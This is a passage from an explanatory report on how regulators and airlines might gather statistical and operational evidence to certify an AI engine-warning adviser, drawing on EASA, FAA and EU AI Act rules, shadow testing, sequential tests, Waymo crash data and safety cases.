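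An SAE ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. A public consultation followed from August to mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). At that time, the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* gives a later target, the third quarter of 2026. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

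The delay also affects EASA's rules, because NPA 2025-07 refers to the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues reported that EASA was already worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support its rulemaking.

### The FAA starts with individual projects

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance describes the agency's strategy but does not set rules. The FAA is using individual applications to find out what evidence it needs before it writes broader standards, whereas EASA is writing general guidance before it approves systems.

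Bezzecchi and colleagues list seven principles in the roadmap, several of which affect what an applicant would have to show. The FAA wants to use existing safety processes unless they are clearly inadequate, start with functions that can do little harm, and gain experience in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft and drones. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after approval, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service, and will at first approve only learned AI. An adviser whose supplier could change the model at will would not qualify. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, since the people who design and develop a system remain accountable for it.

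Collins Aerospace, for example, gave the FAA a description of its network that suggests a cruising altitude and of the network's operating domain, an account of the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The network is a level D function, meaning its errors could have only minor effects, and the pilot always makes the decision. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules and recorded this in an "issue paper", the FAA's usual document for new certification questions.

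Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the project as proof that existing processes can handle a neural network. It is a useful precedent, but an easy case. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, and engineers can use that algorithm to calculate the right altitude for as many test cases as they like. No such algorithm exists for an engine warning with conflicting gauges, so for each test case somebody has to find out what was wrong with the engine or ask experts which advice was acceptable.

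In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics for which it expects each applicant to set requirements and provide evidence.

| Characteristic | Question for the engine adviser |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely does its advice match the expected advice? |
| Behaviour | What does it do inside its operating domain, and what does it do outside it? |
| Expected error | How often will it be wrong on new warnings? |
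| Level of confidence | How certain is that estimate? |
| Sensitivity | Does a small change in a gauge reading change the advice? |
| Data completeness | Do the data cover the full range of valid inputs? |

Most of these questions are about the finished system, and the FAA's main concern about ED-324 is that it concentrates on the development process instead. The concern is reasonable for language models, because a company can test another firm's model without knowing much about how it was trained. But testing alone can't demonstrate very low failure rates, so evidence about development is still necessary for systems whose failures could be catastrophic. If the two authorities continue to ask for different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify the same system twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend joint pilot projects and more use of the agreement that lets the United States and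 the EU accept each other's certification findings.

A more recent American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), covers work from 2021 to 2024 and evaluates current verification and validation methods. It acknowledges uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Because it is a research report, it doesn't change what applicants have to do.

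### How the EU's AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law, Regulation 2018/1139, so that the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. The requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2, and cover risk management, data governance, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

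EASA's job is to turn those requirements into aviation rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists the safe use of AI in response to Section 2 as its first objective. NPA 2025-07 is the first result. Until the aviation rules are in place, a manufacturer can't learn from the AI Act alone what evidence the engine adviser needs.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in phases. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The dates in the future aviation rules will matter more for the engine adviser.

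One requirement in the Act bears directly on statistical testing. Under Article 9, developers of high-risk systems must test them against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. This would prevent a developer from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results, but the Act does not specify the thresholds.

### Who chooses the numbers?

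Applicants mostly choose their own numerical criteria. EASA's learning-assurance objectives, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them, do not set a minimum number of test cases, a confidence level or a number of aircraft types. Neither do the FAA's six characteristics or the published outline of ED-324. The applicant proposes metrics and evidence, and the authority decides whether they are good enough. The questions EASA suggests for other authorities cover whether the validation evidence includes normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, but not how many cases of each kind an applicant needs.

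The failure rate a test can rule out depends on the number of cases and the confidence level. Suppose one applicant tests an adviser on 30 independent incidents, another tests a similar adviser on 299, and neither adviser fails. Both applicants can report a perfect score, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 9.5% for the first adviser and 1% for the second. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 299 cases without a failure at 95% confidence, but only 161 at 80%.

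Regulators have a good case for leaving the number of tests open, because no single minimum would suit every use. Three hundred incidents might be excessive for a tool that helps an analyst find old reports. The earlier calculation, which assumed the crew would catch none of the system's errors, required 299,572 error-free cases for an adviser whose errors could be catastrophic. A fixed number could also encourage developers to reach it with easy or closely related incidents. EASA wants the amount of evidence to reflect the risk and how much people rely on the system, and the objectives in the draft industry standard vary in a similar way.

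The argument for fixed minimums is that applicants have a financial interest in small tests. Without a common standard, each authority has to judge each proposal separately, and an authority with few AI specialists may struggle to challenge a confident applicant. Common minimums would also help the FAA and EASA accept each other's findings. Aviation already uses fixed numbers where they help, such as the limits on failure conditions.

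These arguments apply to different numbers. The required failure rate and the number of cases should vary with the use, but the confidence level need not. Regulators could require 95% confidence from everyone, define what counts as an independent case, and make applicants derive the permitted failure rate from the severity of the failure condition. Applicants would then calculate the number of cases from that rate and the confidence level. They would still have to defend assumptions such as how often crews need advice and how often crews catch mistakes, but regulators could see how each assumption changed the number of cases.

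Requiring evidence from a fixed number of aircraft types makes less sense, because regulators can approve a system for one type at a time, as they did with Garmin Autoland. An applicant that wants approval for a single type doesn't need evidence from ten.

### When a tool needs qualification

Investigators and airlines may also use AI on the ground, where it never advises a crew. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA recommends deciding case by case whether a tool used by an approved organisation needs qualification, which means showing that the tool is reliable enough for people to use its output without checking all of it. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on unverified output for safety-related work, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Developers of conventional software apply a similar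 test to their own tools.

Suppose an airline's safety department uses a language model to summarise engine incidents. The tool needs qualification if an analyst relies on the summary alone to decide which engines to inspect. It probably doesn't if the analyst checks every statement against the original report, although it may then save little time.

Reading every report a model flags is only a partial check of the model. Suppose a model searches 10,000 reports for signs of oil loss, and analysts read all 300 that it flags. They will catch the false alarms, but not any cases the model missed in the other 9,700. If they also read a random sample of 299 of those 9,700 and found no oil loss, they could be 95% confident that the model had missed it in fewer than 1% of them, which could still be as many as 96 reports.

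The check also has to be independent, so agreement from a second language model isn't enough, because it may repeat the first one's mistakes. This recommendation isn't aimed at official accident investigators, because they work separately from the regulator and are not organisations that EASA approves. They would still be wise to apply the same test, since an overlooked report could leave a hazard undiscovered.

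How to qualify an AI tool is not yet settled. A presentation by Waller lists "trustworthy AI tools" as a separate part of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027, alongside rulemaking. Issue 02 does address the software that trains a model. Applicants should qualify that software if they use the training process as evidence that the model is safe, but EASA prefers them to rely mainly on evidence about the finished model.

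The same reasoning applies to the tools that test the engine adviser. If a language model marks 10,000 of the adviser's answers and experts check 200 of them, the developer relies on the automatic judge for the other 9,800. The developer would need to correct for the judge's errors, or have experts mark every answer that the safety argument depends on.

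## How could the evidence be gathered in stages, before and after approval?

Because regulators leave most of the numbers to the applicant, a developer has to propose a programme of tests and defend it. The programme below is an illustration for the engine adviser, not a standard. It assumes an airline with 500 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year. As in the original example, it also assumes that crews catch nine errors in ten, so the adviser's advice can be unsafe on no more than 1% of warnings.

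| Stage | Question | Pass mark | Result that stops the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | What is the adviser for, where will it operate, and what counts as a failure? | Two separate expert panels agree on which sample recommendations are unsafe; the regulator holds a dated copy of every pass mark | The panels still disagree after a rewrite |
| 2. Past incidents | Is the advice sound on real warnings that the model has never seen? | No unsafe advice on 150 unpublished incidents | Unsafe advice on any of them |
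| 3. Simulation | What happens when rare faults coincide? | No prohibited action gets past the monitor in 2,995 cases designed to provoke one | One gets past |
| 4. Crew trials | Do crews decide at least as well with the adviser, and do they catch its errors? | Decisions within the agreed margin; all 29 crews reject the planted wrong advice | Decisions outside the margin, or one crew accepts the wrong advice |
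| 5. Shadow operation | Does the whole system work on live warnings? | 299 warnings without unsafe advice | Unsafe advice on any of them |
| 6. Limited use, after approval | Does service match the trials? | One year on 100 aircraft with no alarm | A prohibited action reaches a crew, or the failure count sets off the alarm described below |
| 7. Wider use | Does the result hold for the next aircraft type? | Stages 2 to 5 again for that type | Any stopping result on that type |

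After a stop, the developer can repair the adviser, but the repaired version starts again at stage 2 with new incidents.

The cheap tests come before the expensive ones. An adviser that is wrong on 5% of warnings has less than one chance in 2,000 of passing stage 2, so it would rarely reach shadow operation. Good advisers could also fail. One that is wrong on only 0.1% of warnings, a tenth of the limit, has a 36% chance of at least one failure in stages 2 and 5.

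This programme would most likely fail at stage 4. The students in Skitka's experiment followed 65% of the wrong instructions, far more than the one in ten that the 1% limit assumes. If the developer can't claim credit for crews' checks, the limit falls to 0.1%, and shadow operation needs 2,995 clean warnings, which the 500 aircraft would take 20 years to produce.

### Two years in shadow

In shadow operation, the adviser receives live data whenever a warning sounds and writes a recommendation, which the aircraft stores without showing it to anyone on board. This tests how the adviser handles conditions that a file of past incidents can't test, such as a late weather report or a manual page that the airline replaced last week. It also includes the easy warnings that are missing from voluntary reports.

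At one warning per 10,000 flight hours, collecting 299 warnings takes about 3 million hours. The airline's 500 aircraft fly 1.5 million hours a year, so the stage lasts two years. The main drawbacks are the delay and the expense of the recording equipment and the experts' time, since the flights would take place anyway. If other airlines with the same aircraft type joined and brought the fleet to 1,500 aircraft, eight months would be enough.

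The supplier may release several new versions of the language model during the two years that the airline keeps the current one unchanged. The airline should therefore store everything the adviser received, so that it can later run a new version on the same warnings, provided nobody has used them to improve that version.

Shadow results are also comparable only until the crew's actions differ from the adviser's recommendations. If the adviser recommends a shutdown and the crew keep the engine running, every later reading comes from a flight with the engine still running. Experts should score only the advice given before that point. Since no crew sees the advice, this stage also can't show whether anyone would have followed it.

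### When nobody flew the alternative

Suppose the adviser recommended diverting, but the crew continued and landed safely. The safe landing doesn't prove the adviser wrong. If continuing carried a 2% risk of losing the engine, it would still end well 98 times out of 100.

US Airways Flight 1549 shows how hard the comparison can be. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of an Airbus A320 just after take-off from LaGuardia Airport in New York, and the captain landed on the Hudson River. FAA's *US Airways Flight 1549 Accident Board Findings* (2025) records that the recovered parts showed no earlier engine fault, but this did not establish whether the captain had chosen well. Pilots then flew the alternative in a simulator. CBS News' *NTSB* reports that an immediate turn back to LaGuardia would have succeeded, "barely". However, HeraldNet's *Safety board weighs lessons from Hudson River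 ditching* notes that the captain would have had to decide with little or no time to assess the situation. The investigators, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, concluded that ditching gave the highest probability of survival.

For the engine adviser, mechanics can first establish what was wrong with the engine. A panel then rates the crew's choice and the adviser's by the same blind method as in the comparison with pilots, without learning how the flight ended. If the panel can't decide, pilots can fly the rejected option in a simulator, with a realistic delay for reading the advice and checking the gauges. The panel also has to rate the cases where the crew and the adviser agreed, because one faulty sensor may have misled both.

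Some cases will stay unresolved, so the plan should set a rule in advance for counting them. With three of the 299 in doubt and the rest clean, the upper bound is 1% if the three count as successes but about 2.6% if they count as failures, in which case the adviser would not pass.

### Looking at the results as they arrive

Safety staff will look at the shadow results long before the 299th warning, as they should. But if each look is another chance to declare success, an inadequate adviser is more likely to pass. In the earlier example, an adviser that is wrong exactly 1% of the time had a 5% chance of passing the 299-case test. Extending the test to 473 cases after a failure raised that chance to 7.6%. Allowing further extensions to 628 warnings after a second failure and 773 after a third raises it to 10.7%. With no limit on extensions, the adviser would be certain to pass eventually, though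 it might take an extremely long time.

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this. It compares two failure rates chosen in advance, here a good rate of 0.1% and an unacceptable one of 1%. A score starts at 1 and changes with each case:

- after a clean case, multiply it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009;
- after a failure, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.

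The adviser passes if the score reaches 20. For an adviser with a failure rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, and for a worse adviser it is below 1. In both cases the score starts at 1 and doesn't rise on average, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it.

If no failures occur, being free to check the results along the way raises the requirement only slightly, from 299 clean warnings to 332, which adds about eleven weeks of flying. Each failure adds roughly 254 clean warnings. A developer who wants to use this test has to choose it in stage 1, in place of the fixed count.

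The same method can raise an alarm in service. The second score compares a failure rate of 5% with the permitted 1%, so a failure multiplies it by 5 and a clean case by about 0.96. Three failures in the first 47 warnings would take the score past 20 and set off the alarm, while an adviser that stays within its limit has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so. After 300 clean warnings, however, the score would be so low that only ten failures in a row would bring it back up to 20. To detect an adviser that gets worse later, staff can stop the score from falling below 1, but they will then get occasional false alarms.

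### Widening use, near misses and withdrawal

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to decide how fast to expand operation. The method calculates the probability of completing a given amount of future operation without a mishap. The "confidence horizon" is the amount for which the risk stays acceptable, and it grows with each case completed without a mishap.

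Suppose the assessors are 90% sure that the monitor will never let a prohibited action through, and make the least favourable assumption about the other 10%. After 300 warnings with no such action, the chance of at least one in the next 300 warnings is at most 2.6%, and the chance of at least one in the next 900 is at most 4.9%. An airline that accepts a 5% risk could therefore plan for about three times as many warnings as it has seen. A fleet of 500 aircraft would take six years to produce those 900 warnings, but a fleet of 1,500 would take only two, so the faster the fleet grows, the sooner the next review is due.

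Most of this reassurance comes from the assessors' initial 90% confidence. If they were only 50% sure, the risk over the next 900 warnings could be about 30%, and the passengers on those flights would bear it. Somebody outside the company should therefore examine the reasons for the starting figure before the first passenger flight with the adviser.

Evidence from one aircraft type is also of limited use for the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) works through a similar problem for self-driving vehicles. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence in the system is 84%. Adding 1,000 from the old conditions raises it to about 90%, where it levels off. The example assumes the new conditions have fewer adverse scenarios than the old ones, which an airline can't assume about its next aircraft type.

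Once the adviser is in use, the airline should count every unsafe recommendation, including those that crews reject. If crews catch nine errors in ten, counting only the errors they follow would discard 90% of the evidence. Bishop and colleagues call such early signs "leading indicators" and accidents "lagging indicators". They note that aviation has required incident reports for decades, while accident rates have fallen. Aircraft should record the adviser's near misses automatically, because crews may not report an error that they corrected in seconds. The crew can then explain in a report how they noticed the error.

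Performance can also drift without any incident. In an example from *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), operators relax a safeguard on a learned system that helps an aircraft taxi, so the system stays engaged after larger position errors than the design allows. The calculated risk can then exceed its target before anyone sees a safety effect. According to the paper, the measure should still count failures by the original rule. Similarly, if crews start skipping the gauge check before they accept the engine adviser's recommendation, the airline should record each skipped check as a lapse, even if skipping it has become normal.

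*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) finds that practical guidance for operation remains vague or relies on processes that developers and operators run themselves. The airline should at least decide before the first flight who can withdraw the adviser and what crews will use instead. It could also withdraw only part of the adviser, for example by turning off shutdown recommendations but still displaying the checklist. The Arizona news report *Data* describes a similar step by the driverless taxi company Waymo, which paused its freeway service in May 2026 because of problems around construction sites, although federal data showed no such incidents in Phoenix.

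### What driverless taxis can measure

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, also shows what evidence from use can look like when the events are common. On 24 September, Waymo (2026) updated its comparison with human drivers to cover 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, up to the end of June. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it published.

| Crashes with this outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
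|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| An airbag inflates in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues describe an earlier round of the same comparison, at 56.7 million miles. The human figures come from police records and mileage in the same areas. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury count because about a third of injury crashes go unreported. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three Waymo crashes, so its 95% interval is roughly 85% to 99%, assuming the human figure is exact. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

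The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, has checked the claim independently. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million miles and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. IIHS warns that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, partly because companies don't have to report mileage and only Waymo does. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. This method covers every reporting company but can't show how often any of them crashes.

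Critics also dispute the benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic braking. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the change from current conditions. It also cites an insurance study in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models, which largely addresses the objection about old cars but is a weaker answer to the one about distracted drivers. The safety researcher Phil Koopman adds that summary dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

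Two further limits matter for aviation. Waymo pools data from different software versions, so the totals don't show how safe the latest one is. It also says it has too few miles to compare deaths. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles assumes a fleet with no deaths, but *Data* describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and another car then hit him. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles.

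An airline can't copy this approach because serious accidents are too rare. Suppose one engine warning in 1,000 ends in a serious accident when crews have no adviser. That is one accident per 10 million flight hours, or one every six or seven years for the 500 aircraft. The fleet would have to fly for nearly 400 years before human crews would have had 58 accidents, the number in Waymo's comparison. Stages 5 and 6 therefore count unsafe recommendations, which are more common than accidents, and depend on experts to recognise them.

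### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for the engine adviser would rest on several smaller claims, including that the adviser gives unsafe advice on less than 1% of warnings, that crews catch nine out of ten errors, and that crews need the adviser no more than once per 10,000 hours. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls such an argument "complementary" because each claim covers a different part of the whole and all of them have to hold.

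Doubts about the components of an argument like this add up quickly. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case for the claim that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had seven components. Assuming they were independent, 95% confidence in each would give only 70% confidence in the whole, and reaching 95% would require 99.3% confidence in each.

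Evidence can also be "alternative", meaning that different pieces support the same claim. Past incidents, simulation and shadow operation all support the claim about unsafe advice. If each has a 20% chance of being misleading, and these chances are independent, there is a 0.8% chance that all three are misleading.

But the same panel may have defined unsafe advice for all three. If there is a 10% chance that its definition is wrong, and a wrong definition makes every result misleading, the chance that all three mislead is about 10.1%, even though each piece still has a 20% chance of misleading on its own. A hundred more tests with that definition could not bring that chance below 10%, but a second panel with its own definition might. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a more extreme result, in which assessors who doubt that tests are independent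 can eventually become less confident in a reliability bound as clean results accumulate, unless they allow some chance that the software has no faults.

Britain's nuclear regulator asks for two kinds of evidence. According to Bishop and colleagues, one "leg" of the argument covers how well the developer built the system, and the other covers independent checks, including statistical testing. They consider this more realistic than civil aviation's practice of accepting good development methods without a statistical demonstration. The two-leg approach would suit the engine adviser, although a developer that uses another firm's language model would have little evidence for the first leg.

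One objection to safety cases is that their authors want to reach a particular answer. *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (2015) warns that self-assessment makes them "self-righteous". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer cited in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. An example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

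Barrett and colleagues reply that developers should appoint challengers, some from outside the company, to find flaws in the argument. This is a good remedy if the challengers can see the raw results and the regulator sees their findings.

Critics can also object that the confidence figures are guesses. Barrett and colleagues concede that credible figures are very hard to obtain. They tried having language models act as an expert panel, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But models often make the same errors, so a reproducible estimate may still be wrong. The figures are more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding whether to approve the system.

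A safety case can also go out of date, so the airline should check each claim against service records. Suppose crews need the adviser every 5,000 hours instead of the expected 10,000. The permitted rate of unsafe advice then falls to 0.5%, and the developer needs 598 warnings without unsafe advice instead of 299, although they arrive twice as fast as expected.

### Early approval or delay

During each year of testing, crews go without help that might have prevented an accident. Waymo makes this argument for driverless cars, citing a RAND study in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

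Whether to complete a two-year shadow stage before approving the engine adviser depends on how likely the adviser is to be worse than its developer believes. Suppose crews without it make bad decisions on 2% of warnings. A good adviser would cut this to 1.5%, while a bad one that crews trusted too much would raise it to 4%. Over the 300 warnings in the shadow stage, delaying a good adviser would lead to 1.5 more bad decisions than approving it early, and approving a bad one early would lead to six more than waiting. Waiting is better if the chance that the adviser is bad exceeds 20%. In the LISA study, two pilots crashed after a language model gave them the wrong flap setting, so a regulator could reasonably put the chance above 20%.

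*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) makes a more careful case for early release. Traditional safety engineering assumes that the first unit sold is safe enough, which may be impossible to show for machine learning. Koopman and Wagner would accept some uncertainty if the expected level of safety is acceptable and feedback from use reduces the uncertainty quickly.

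Feedback on engine warnings is slow. If the bad adviser went straight into service on all 500 aircraft, two years of use would produce about 12 bad decisions instead of the usual six. At the usual rate, 12 or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the airline would have fairly clear evidence of a problem only after those two years. Shadow operation would have revealed the problem at least as soon, without exposing passengers to the six extra bad decisions.

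The airline could give crews the checklist display and the list of open airports after the first four stages, without waiting two years, because crews can check both quickly. The recommendation to shut down an engine would stay in shadow.
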